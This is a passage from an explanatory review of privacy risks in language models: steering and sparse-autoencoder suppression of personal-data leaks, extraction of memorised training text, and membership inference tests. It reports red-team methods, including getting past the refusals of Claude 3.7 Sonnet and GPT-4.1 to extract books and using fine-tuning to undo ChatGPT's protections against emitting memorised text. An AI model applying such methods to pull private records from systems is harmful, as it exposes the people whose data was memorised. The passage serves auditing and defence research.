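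The model's guess about a user may also affect its advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 to choose between stereotypically male and female jobs for a user whose favourite sports were stored in its memory. It recommended the male job 83% of the time when the sports were typically male and 63% of the time when they were typically female. Yet it refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". The researchers couldn't see GPT-5's activations, so the sports may have influenced the advice directly, without any guess about gender. Either way, a test that only stated the user's gender would have missed the difference.

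Explanations of activations can also contain the user's own words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders sometimes reproduce sentences from the input verbatim. Their audit covered some real users' conversations. If an auditor deleted such conversations but kept the explanations, some of the users' text could remain in the audit files.

People also don't need to train a new autoencoder for every model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which verbalizers trained on four open-weight models read copies later fine-tuned to hide a word. The verbalizers named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copies hiding different words had received the same user message, so the message could not have revealed the word. If the clinic's model leaked, a stranger could therefore try a verbalizer made for the original open-weight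 model. It might not return anything from a patient's letter, though, because a single word that affects everything a model writes is much easier to find than one letter among thousands.

### Turning the features against leaks

If adding the steering vector v makes a model release more personal data, subtracting it may make the model release less. When Marchyok and colleagues subtracted it from their smallest model, plain sampling recovered between 5% and 23% fewer personal details, depending on the type of detail and the email collection, and the text still read well. With the stronger prompts, the reduction was much larger, and on the Enron emails the counts of addresses and phone numbers fell to zero. But the model's writing also deteriorated there, so part of the drop may have occurred because the model no longer wrote proper text.

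More selective methods have done better. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (*PrivacyScalpel*, 2025) fine-tuned two models on the Enron emails, then asked them for the email addresses of 3,300 people, requesting each address in four ways. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features most active around email addresses, and weakened those features or switched them off while the model generated text.

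Gemma 2 2B originally gave the correct address in 5.15% of cases. With the best version of the method, it never did, and its average accuracy on three sets of general-knowledge and science questions fell only from 58.5% to 58.2%. In Llama 2 7B, leakage fell from 2.9% to zero and accuracy from 65.8% to 65.3%. Other versions also stopped the leaks but lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points. Changing the autoencoder's features usually preserved more accuracy than changing the raw activations.

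The half-point loss is small, but the tests did not measure whether the model could still give out addresses that it should, such as a shop's contact address. The method targets email addresses in general, so it may well suppress those too. The result of zero also comes from a fixed set of prompts. Marchyok's team found that different methods recover different records, so another method might still extract some of the addresses. The intervention also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without it.

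Attempts to suppress memorisation in general have been less precise. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B for the opening lines of 40 well-known books while steering it with randomly chosen features. Strong steering reduced recall whichever feature they used, and whether they added or subtracted it. They could not find a feature specific to memorisation. When asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model steered with a San Francisco feature described a chilly morning in that city.

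Steering also made the model worse at paraphrasing. A score for how well its paraphrases kept the original meaning fell from 59.4 to 50.3 with steering in a late layer, and to 42.2 in an early one. Suri and colleagues consider the method promising if developers steer late layers moderately. But if any strong disturbance stops a model from recalling a book, the loss of recall is poor evidence that the method has found where memorised text is stored. The study also used famous novels, so it can't show how the method would affect recall of a patient's record.

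A developer can also use internal features to detect personal data without changing what the model writes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested probes and sparse autoencoders on a small separate model that reads text and flags each token that looks like personal data. The company trained the detectors on synthetic examples to avoid using real users' details, then applied them to real data from a working service. Access to activations helped protect privacy here, although the detector still had to read users' text.

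### Whose information it is

Much of the evidence suggests that models represent the type of information, regardless of whose it is, so an auditor may not be able to block private details and still read other facts. Marchyok and colleagues learned directions from mixes of real training data and details the model had made up, and varied the share that was real. That share had no consistent effect, and in the test they plot, the best direction came from a set in which only 25% of the details were real. The direction therefore seems to mean something like "an email address comes next", whether or not that address belongs to anyone.

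The features in *PrivacyScalpel* look similarly general. A probe on the first layer could tell text with an email address from text without one 93% of the time, and the best result was 95%. The first layer does little processing, which suggests that the probe mostly recognises what an address looks like. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces how a model infers that a user who likes lifting heavy weights is male. Some of the units involved have labels such as "tokens related to gender", which would fit text about anybody. *The Model's Tell* (2026) cautions that even a direction derived from actual leaks may mix several factors that merely accompany leaking.

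Activations can, however, distinguish the user's traits from other people's, at least in short, scripted conversations where everyone's traits are explicit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti included other people in their training conversations, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probes had to learn which trait belonged to the user. The probes still separated the groups almost perfectly in the three larger models.

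A more surprising exception comes from the refusal study, in which Nakka and colleagues asked the same question about all 863 people and changed only the name. The probes could still often predict from the activations whether the model would refuse, so something about the name affected how the model treated the question. The researchers had chosen only people for whom the information was public. The models therefore withheld some public facts and gave out others, and whether the information was public can't explain the difference.

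Whether a detail is private depends on whom it concerns, what that person has agreed to, and who is asking. An auditor who wants to block private details needs to know all three, but the model often has no information about the last two. If a patient's doctor and the patient's employer typed the same question into the clinic's assistant, with the same hidden context, the model would compute the same activations for both.

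## Recovering memorised training text

Someone can extract a letter from the clinic's model without access to its activations. If the model has memorised the letter closely enough, a person who types the first lines may get the rest back word for word. Researchers have recovered emails, news articles and whole novels from language models by sending text and reading the replies. How worried the clinic should be depends on why models memorise some texts and not others, and on how carefully someone has tested its model for memorised text.

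### Why models store some texts word for word

Each time a text appears in training, the model's weights shift slightly towards predicting it. Later documents can largely undo a single shift, but a text that appears a hundred times causes a hundred of them. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that extraction of sensitive information rises sharply the more often it appears in fine-tuning data, but the point at which the rise begins differs substantially between models, and even between training runs. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its letters therefore can't adopt a rule such as "fewer than five copies is safe". The letters may also contain more copies than the clinic thinks, because staff paste the same diagnosis or list of medicines into letter after letter.

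Larger models memorise more of their training text. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) compared open-weight models of several sizes. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 samples from the Enron emails, which were in the training data, and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters did so for 0.76% of the samples, one with 2.8 billion for 1.3%, and one with 12 billion for 3.07%.

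The distinctiveness of a text also matters, although its effect is harder to separate from the problem of measuring memorisation. A model can write "please do not hesitate to contact us" without storing any one letter, because thousands of letters end that way. It cannot produce a real phone number this way, but most such strings appear too rarely for the model to retain them.

### Testing with and without the text

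The test on the Enron emails is an example of discoverable extraction. The tester already has a training text, splits it into two parts (usually 50 tokens each), gives the model the first part and looks for the second in the reply. Developers often report the result when they release a model. The clinic can run this test on its own letters, but a stranger who doesn't have them can't. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines extractable memorisation as training text that someone can recover efficiently by querying a model without knowing what was in the training data.

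Discoverable extraction usually relies on greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The model then gives the same reply every time, and the test returns a plain yes or no. Commercial services mostly pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different reply. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of a leak. Let q be the probability that one attempt produces the whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

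q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

One attempt fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a memorised passage. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see nothing and report no leak. But the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the passage at least once. With about 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%. For a phone number or a card number, one success is enough if the person can check it elsewhere.

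Greedy decoding can miss a leak no matter how often the tester repeats it. In one of the team's examples, the model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the next correct token was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token and diverged from the original text. Random sampling produced the full passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a user would see a passage. If a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 87%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but q, the chance of sampling the whole passage in one attempt, is only about 0.001, so an ordinary user would rarely see it. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took more than 17 attempts per passage for the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing to match the share that greedy decoding reproduced.

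With no limit on attempts, the share of Enron samples that the 12-billion-parameter model could produce rose from 3.07% to 16.07%. It could not rise further because the software in this test chose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it could never produce a passage that required a token outside those 40.

A tester with grey-box access, who can read the model's log-probabilities, can run a known passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens to find how likely the model is to reproduce it. A tester with only black-box access has to sample repeatedly, may need thousands of attempts, and could stop before the passage appears.

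### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed about 600 passages by hand, partly by searching the web. By 2023, Nasr's team was extracting gigabytes from open-weight models and had begun to recover text from ChatGPT.

The fullest account of that work is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The companies do not publish their training data, so the team assembled 9 terabytes of public web text as a substitute. They counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, exactly matched text in the substitute. This method misses memorised text that was in the real training data but not in the substitute, so the counts are lower bounds.

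Nine open-weight models each generated a billion tokens when prompted with random scraps of Wikipedia. Between 0.09% and 1.4% of each model's output was memorised text, which included between about 109,000 and 2.9 million distinct passages. Size did not explain all of the variation. The OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters repeated less memorised text than a Pythia model with 1.4 billion, so the effect of size is clearest among models that share a design and a training set.

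The same test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, found that only 0.02% of its output was memorised. The figure was 0.85% for a version that OpenAI had not trained to hold conversations. Either the chat model had memorised much less text, which was unlikely for such a capable model, or its later training kept the memorised text out of its replies.

Nasr and colleagues found that the safeguards on OpenAI's models hid memorised text but did not remove it. Using text prompts alone, they recovered 27,171 distinct passages from GPT-3.5 for $200. They also used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which raised the share of replies containing memorised text from 0.3% to 23.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 1.0% to 20.5% for GPT-4. They did not count text from their own fine-tuning examples. They got much less from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, where they recovered text from 23 documents for $113.

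Some of this output was personal. Automated tools flagged a phone number or email address in 1,455 (9.5%) of 15,309 GPT-3.5 replies to the text-only method. The tools make mistakes, and they count a company's switchboard number the same as a person's mobile number. The team could confirm that text was memorised only if it was already on the public web. That makes the finding less alarming for the people concerned, but it does not show how much licensed or private text the models might return. OpenAI has since blocked the text-only method. The researchers thought fine-tuning would be harder to block without major changes to the service.

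Even a successful attack recovers only part of the text a model has memorised. Before chat training, 9.6% of replies from Llama 2 70B contained memorised text. The chat version produced none, and fine-tuning it raised the figure only to 3.7%. The missing text may still be in the weights, so a low recovery rate does not show that the model memorised little.

Models can reproduce data from post-training as well as pre-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that many of the outputs extracted from open models were identical or very close to post-training examples. The clinic would add its letters during post-training.

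### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover whole books rather than passages of 50 tokens, which are a short paragraph at most. In August and September 2025 they tested 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, on four models then in commercial use. They gave each model a short opening passage from the book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it refused, reached an ending or used up the budget.

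They scored the result as

share recovered = matched words / words in the book

A word counted only if it belonged to a nearly exact passage of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. Scattered phrases, plot summaries and imitations of the author's style scored nothing. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the continuation requests |
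|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening when asked. The other two refused until the team got past their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

Most other combinations of book and model gave 10% or less, but even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text. Grok 3 returned 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words. The first step failed with every model for *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books. It also failed for a novel the team had included as a check because it was published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

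Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. They tuned the procedure separately for each model and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and repeated refused requests, they recovered more.

The choice of books limits how far the results generalise, because the team mostly picked titles that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was already known to have memorised heavily. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues) measured 200 books in a range of open-weight models and found that the amount memorised varied widely with the model family, the model's size and the book. A few books were memorised in full. Famous novels circulate in many copies and are often quoted,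 whereas a patient's letter may occur only once. The team's study is therefore good evidence that a commercial model can hold a very long text, but readers can infer little from it about how often such a model holds an obscure one.

Developers have since replaced all four models. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, includes a small check on more recent GPT models. The study had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, including papers from 2019 that were probably in the training data. Outside the abstracts, the GPT models' versions shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals. This suggests that word-for-word copying is rare in that kind of ordinary use, but nobody was trying to extract training text, so the result can't show what a determined person would recover.

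### Memorised or merely predictable

A capable model sometimes reproduces a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, because the sentence is easy to guess. Some researchers go further and argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, since models can complete passages word for word even when those passages were not in their training data.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measure how much text a model can reproduce by guessing. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the data's December 2023 cutoff. They matched these with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model could not have memorised the later passages, so any that it reproduced must have been predictable.

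When the test asked for only the next 10 tokens, the model got them exactly right for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for 1.84% of the later passages, about a quarter of the rate for training passages, which gives an estimate of how often matches happen by luck. A study that looked only at training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which on inspection turned out to contain text from before the cut-off.

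The same comparison can set the standard for a particular passage. Let s be the passage under test and N the number of comparison passages. The tester scores all of them by q, the probability that the model produces them, and computes

p̂(s) = (1 + number of comparison passages scoring at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If the model never saw s, then s is no more likely to score near the top than any other passage of the same kind. With 5,000 comparison passages, a tester who wants a false alarm rate of at most one in a thousand claims memorisation only if no more than four of them score at least as high as s.

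At that standard, after subtracting false alarms, the team could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token passages to memorisation, but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones. The short passages had produced ten times as many exact matches, but those matches were weaker evidence of memorisation. A tester can run the same comparison on personal data, where length is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence because a phone number is short but very hard to guess.

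The test has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the comparison texts being similar to the training text but new to the model, and a recent text may quote an old one. Cooper and colleagues suspect that such overlap explains some of the cases in which models seemed to complete text they had never seen. Second, a passage that fails the test may still be in the weights, in a form that this method of prompting does not recover.

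*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that, after researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to write full passages from plot summaries, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. The measure counts any run of five matching words and pools the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the summaries already contained names, events and phrases from the book. In 24 of the 243 results, a model scored between 20% and 51% of a book on this measure even though no single attempt matched more than 20 consecutive words of the corresponding excerpt.

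*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes a check for chance. The models' output for one book matched 11% of an unrelated book on average, well below the averages of 35% and 49% in the main experiments. But that output was generated from a summary of a different book, so the check can't detect words that a model took from the summary of the book being tested. Cooper argues that the researchers needed to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. He accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine. Fine-tuning probably did bring out memorised text, but nobody knows how much of the 85–90% that text accounts for. Cooper also co-authored the studies led by Hayes, Nasr and Ahmed, so he is not a neutral party, and much of the evidence on extraction and how to measure it comes from one overlapping group.

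His team's comparison also showed that a model can memorise far more text than anyone could extract from it. The researchers matched each book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author, and used the later book's most predictable passage as the threshold for memorisation. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

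The bar was extremely low, though, at a probability of 10⁻²¹ for one pair of books. Someone sampling a thousand times a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing a passage with that probability. Within a more realistic 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out exactly. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that the comparison shows the model stored and that someone could obtain with a realistic number of attempts.

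If a letter passes only the first test, the clinic knows it is in the weights, which may matter to a patient who has asked for its deletion. If the letter passes both, a relative could also read it.

### What developers can do about it

Since repetition drives memorisation, an obvious defence is deduplication, or removing repeated text before training. Exact copies are easy to find. Near-copies, such as two versions of a letter with different dates, are harder to find, and the model learns from both. Deduplication also doesn't guarantee that a text that appears once won't be memorised. The threshold in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* shifts, so a developer does not know in advance how many remaining copies are too many.

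Differential privacy does come with a promise. It limits how much any single record can change the trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, M the training method, and S any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. For extraction, this means that if a model trained without the letter would produce it with probability q₀, a model trained with it will do so with probability of at most e^ε · q₀ + δ. With ε = 2, the first term is about 7.4 times q₀. For a letter that nobody could guess, q₀ is practically zero, so δ sets most of the remaining risk.

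Differential privacy's guarantee covers one record, and it weakens quickly when that record is duplicated. If the same letter appears as ten records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), which for ε = 2 is about 485 million. Differential privacy therefore works best after deduplication.

To provide the guarantee, developers typically cap the influence of each record during training and add random noise. Because they add the noise regardless of what a record contains, the model may learn rare but useful medical facts less well, along with private details such as a patient's address. The title of *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) refers to another drawback, hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. In a clinic's assistant, such statements could be worse than a privacy leak.

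Other defences leave the memorised text in the model and try to keep it out of the replies. In *The Files are in the Computer*, written for copyright lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) distinguish between memorisation, which happens during training, and output of the memorised text, which depends on the system around the model. Chat training is one such defence. GPT-3.5 with chat training emitted about 40 times less memorised text than the version without it, but Nasr's team undid the protection with fine-tuning that cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

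Limiting the number of requests helps protect passages with a low q, the chance that a passage appears in a single attempt. In the Enron tests, almost no passage was near certain to appear within ten attempts. But a passage with q = 0.162 has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts, and a limit on each account does little against someone with many accounts.

An output filter compares each reply with a list of protected text and blocks matches. Google's service had such a filter during the book study and sometimes returned an empty reply instead of a passage, but the researchers still recovered three-quarters of the first Harry Potter book. Small changes can defeat a filter that looks only for exact matches. When Cooper and colleagues allowed up to five tokens to differ, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that could be extracted within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to at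 least 18.7%. A looser filter would catch more of these near-copies but also block more legitimate quotations.

To block its patients' letters, the clinic would have to store the letters, or some coded form of them, beside the model, and then protect that copy too. The filter could also leak information. If a relative types a guess at a letter and the assistant suddenly stops, the relative has reason to think the letter exists.

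## Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a record the tester already holds was in a model's training data. Researchers call records that were in the data members, and all others non-members. Knowing that a record is a member can reveal private information. If the clinic had trained its model only on letters to HIV patients, a relative who found out that someone's letter was among them would learn the diagnosis without reading the letter.

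*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defined the problem of testing whether a record was in a model's training data, using a patient's clinical record as an example. Auditors now use the same test to look for copyrighted books and leaked exam questions that a developer has not disclosed. The test works less well on language models than researchers believed a few years ago, because many early successes came from faulty benchmarks, but it can still expose particular people.

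### From a score to a decision

The tester begins by measuring how well the model predicts the record. For a text x of L tokens, the usual score is the average log-probability

s(x) = (1/L) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The score is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the prediction. Training raises the scores of the texts in the training data, so a high score hints at membership.

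It is only a hint, because a standard appointment reminder scores high in almost any model, while a letter full of rare drug names may score low even in a model trained on it. The tester therefore needs to know how a model that never saw the record would score it. The strongest tests train many reference models of the same design as the target and include the record in the training data of about half of them. Suppose a letter scores about −2.6 in the models trained without it, about −2.1 in those trained with it, and −2.0 in the clinic's model. The clinic's model then looks like one that saw the letter. A ratio expresses how strongly:

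Λ(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

Here p_in(s) is how likely the observed score s is for a model trained on the record, and p_out(s) is how likely it is for a model trained without it.

Finally, the tester declares the record a member if Λ(x) is at least some threshold τ. The tester sets τ by computing Λ for known non-members and choosing a value that few of them reach.

A tester needs only grey-box access to compute the score. Most of the computation goes into building the reference models, which also requires similar data and a rough knowledge of how the developer built the target.

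### True and false alarms

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

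None of these numbers gives the chance that a flagged record really is a member, which also depends on how common members are among the records tested. If π is the share of members, then

share of flags that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of other records. Among 10,000 records of which 100 are members, it flags 10 members and 99 non-members, so only 10 of its 109 flags are right. If half of the 10,000 are members, it flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so 500 of its 550 flags are right. Research benchmarks often contain equal numbers of members and non-members, so a test's flags are right far more often there than in a search through records that are mostly non-members.

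Privacy researchers usually report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that this measure focuses on the training records someone could identify with confidence. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) gives equal weight to parts of the curve where the test produces too many false positives for anyone to act on its results.

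### Four thousand models

Training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers had used tests that don't need reference models. These tests often did no better than guessing, either because they were too weak or because language models reveal little about which records they were trained on. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the same design as GPT-2, ranging from 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, for *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). For most experiments, they used 128 reference models.

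The team first trained each model in a single pass through an amount of web text suited to its size, as developers commonly do. Across six model sizes, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, so membership was detectable, but only weakly. More reference models would hardly help, since the gains had almost stopped by the team's final doubling of their number. The AUC rose steadily with model size when every model trained on the same amount of text, but not when the amount was suited to each model's size.

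Training data was easier to detect when a model had seen it more than once. The AUC was 0.744 for a model trained twice on half of the text, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. A clinic that fine-tunes a model may well train it on the same letters several times, so its patients could be easier to detect than the figures for ordinary pre-training suggest.

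Decisions about single records can be unreliable even when the AUC is stable. The researchers trained 127 copies of a model on the same half a million texts, changing only the random seed that set their order. The AUC hardly varied, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. But at an FPR of 2%, the decisions on 18.4% of members split so evenly between the copies that they were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. The problem remained at stricter thresholds. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct flags came from decisions that were this evenly split.

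The order of the training data matters partly because models retain more of the data they were trained on recently. The same letter might therefore be detectable if it came near the end of training but not near the beginning. An intruder has only one finished model to test and may not care why a flag is right. But this is a problem for someone who has to justify the flag, such as an auditor accusing a company, because the test could have missed the letter if the company had shuffled its data differently.

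Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily the test detected a text and how easily a standard extraction test could recover it. So a clinic that has checked whether letters can be extracted from its model still doesn't know whether someone could detect that those letters were in the training data.

### Benchmarks that gave the answer away

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need some texts known to be in the training data and others known not to be. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose what they trained on, so many researchers sorted texts by date. The benchmark WikiMIA treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Old and new articles also differ in subject and wording, so a program can tell them apart without querying any model.

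*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how badly this distorted the results, citing an earlier study in which a classifier that only counted words caught 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%. Researchers call such a test blind because it has no access to the model. It far outperformed the best membership test proposed on that benchmark, so a high score on WikiMIA is no evidence that a model leaked anything.

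Cleaning the data can cause the same problem. Another benchmark, MIMIR, excludes non-members that overlap heavily with the training text but does not apply the same filter to members, so the two groups no longer have the same mix of common and rare material. On some versions of MIMIR, a blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

*CheckMIABench* takes both groups from the training data. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with the order of the training texts. Texts used before the checkpoint are members for that copy, and texts used after it are non-members. Because the developer shuffled the texts before training, the two groups differ only by chance. The team confirmed this with four kinds of blind test, whose AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505.

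On this benchmark, six published membership tests scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly better than guessing. This fits with the weak signal that Hayes and colleagues found, which took large numbers of reference models to detect. Wang and colleagues left Hayes's method out because of its cost. Some kinds of text may be easier to detect than average, since earlier work had found that tests could succeed on code from GitHub.

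The checkpoint method works only if the developer has published the training data, its order and the intermediate models, which the companies behind the leading commercial models have not done. Auditors can therefore use it to learn which tests are generally reliable, but not to check a test's result on a particular commercial model.

### Tests that need only text

Most commercial services do not return the log-probabilities that the usual score requires. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) introduced a test that uses only the model's replies. It also introduced WikiMIA-25, a newer benchmark for trying the test on commercial models. Niu, Ge and Huang then used this benchmark and their own method, described in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), to test three commercial models from 2025.

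| Model | AUC | Members caught at an FPR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 36.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.66 | 22.1% |

These figures would be alarming if they measured membership alone, but they may also reflect other differences between the two groups. A blind test on the same 240 texts would show how much of the success came from those differences. The sample was also small, with 120 members and 120 non-members, so a false positive rate of 5% means six non-members.

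There is some reason to suspect such a difference. The method relies on sample texts known to be members or non-members. It reached an AUC of 0.85 for one open-weight model on the original WikiMIA, which Wang and colleagues criticise, when the samples also came from WikiMIA. With correctly labelled samples from GitHub, the AUC fell to 0.57. Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the samples must match the subject of the text. The drop could also occur if the test partly detects how old a Wikipedia article is.

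Text-only tests need many requests for every record, so they are slow and costly for long documents. This is less of an obstacle for someone checking one patient's record than for an auditor checking a library of books.

### Using membership to recover text

Membership scores can also help a tester extract text they did not already have. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, found that models had only partly memorised about 90% of training sequences, so greedy decoding does not reproduce them. They used membership scores during generation to recover some continuations in which the model's first choice would have been wrong for one or two of ten tokens. Their method needs token probabilities and a reference model, so it does not work where a service returns only text.

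*AttenMIA* (2026) uses membership scores to rank a model's outputs by how likely they are to be training text. The scores come from the model's internal attention signals, so the method requires white-box access. The study also found that removing duplicates from the training data barely changed how well its membership test worked. Deduplication may therefore protect a letter's wording better than it hides the fact that the letter was in the training data.

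The amount recovered varies greatly even within one kind of text. *Leak It* (2026) compares two GitHub documents, both in a model's training data. For one, 24 attempts produced only six different continuations and recovered the original exactly. For the other, every attempt produced a different continuation, and none matched the original. Across the whole dataset, a small group of documents accounted for most of the recovery.

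### An auditor's evidence and an intruder's

The auditor and the intruder run the same test, but they start with different knowledge and can tolerate different errors.

| | Auditor | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Already holds | A book or a set of exam questions | A patient's record, or part of one |
| Wants to learn | Whether the developer trained on it | Whether the patient belongs to the group behind the data |
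| Can combine many records | Often | Rarely, because the interest is in one person |
| Result of a false alarm | An innocent developer faces an accusation | A healthy person may pass for a sick one |

Leaked exam questions are probably the easier case for an auditor. If a model trained on the questions in a public benchmark, its high score may reflect recall more than ability. Each question gives only a weak signal, but combining a thousand of them can give a strong one. In *CheckMIABench*, the standard error of an AUC was about 0.013, so an AUC of 0.55 with samples of that size would be nearly four standard errors above chance. A fair comparison also requires comparable questions that the model did not train on, which an examiner can provide by writing all the questions together and keeping a random half secret. Hayes and colleagues warn that tests that first fine-tune the model add new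 data, which complicates any conclusion about leaked questions.

A publisher seldom has such a set, and the developer may want to hide what it used. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) imagine a dispute in which a judge cannot see the training data and the developer may have paraphrased a work before training on it. To find out whether the tests would still work, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on five collections of text, once with the original wording, once with paraphrases that kept the meaning, and once with paraphrases that also removed names, numbers, dates and layout. They then ran the tests on the original texts.

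With a common, inexpensive form of fine-tuning, the tests' average AUC was 0.66–0.69 on the original wording, depending on the collection. It fell to 0.56–0.60 after paraphrasing and to 0.52–0.55 after the heavier rewriting. A blind test stayed close to 0.5 throughout, so differences between the groups can't explain the result. The best test, which used a reference model, fell from 0.84–0.92 to 0.67–0.75 after paraphrasing, and the share of members it caught at an FPR of 1% fell from 12–20% to 3–8%.

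The team argues that the models trained on paraphrases still held the content of the works, because they answered questions at least as well as models trained on the originals. The support for this is thin, because the model learned little from the originals that the questions could measure. The average score was 47.8 before any fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases.

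Some signal survived paraphrasing. When the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights, the AUC remained between 0.7 and 0.8. Ertan and colleagues reply that a judge needs a fixed threshold, and that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any threshold unreliable. They conclude that membership tests alone are not sufficient proof in a copyright dispute. That seems right for a single work, and the coin-flip decisions in Hayes and colleagues' study support it. The results also mean that a negative test doesn't clear a developer. A test can still give an auditor a reason to ask for the developer's records.

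### What an intruder learns about a patient

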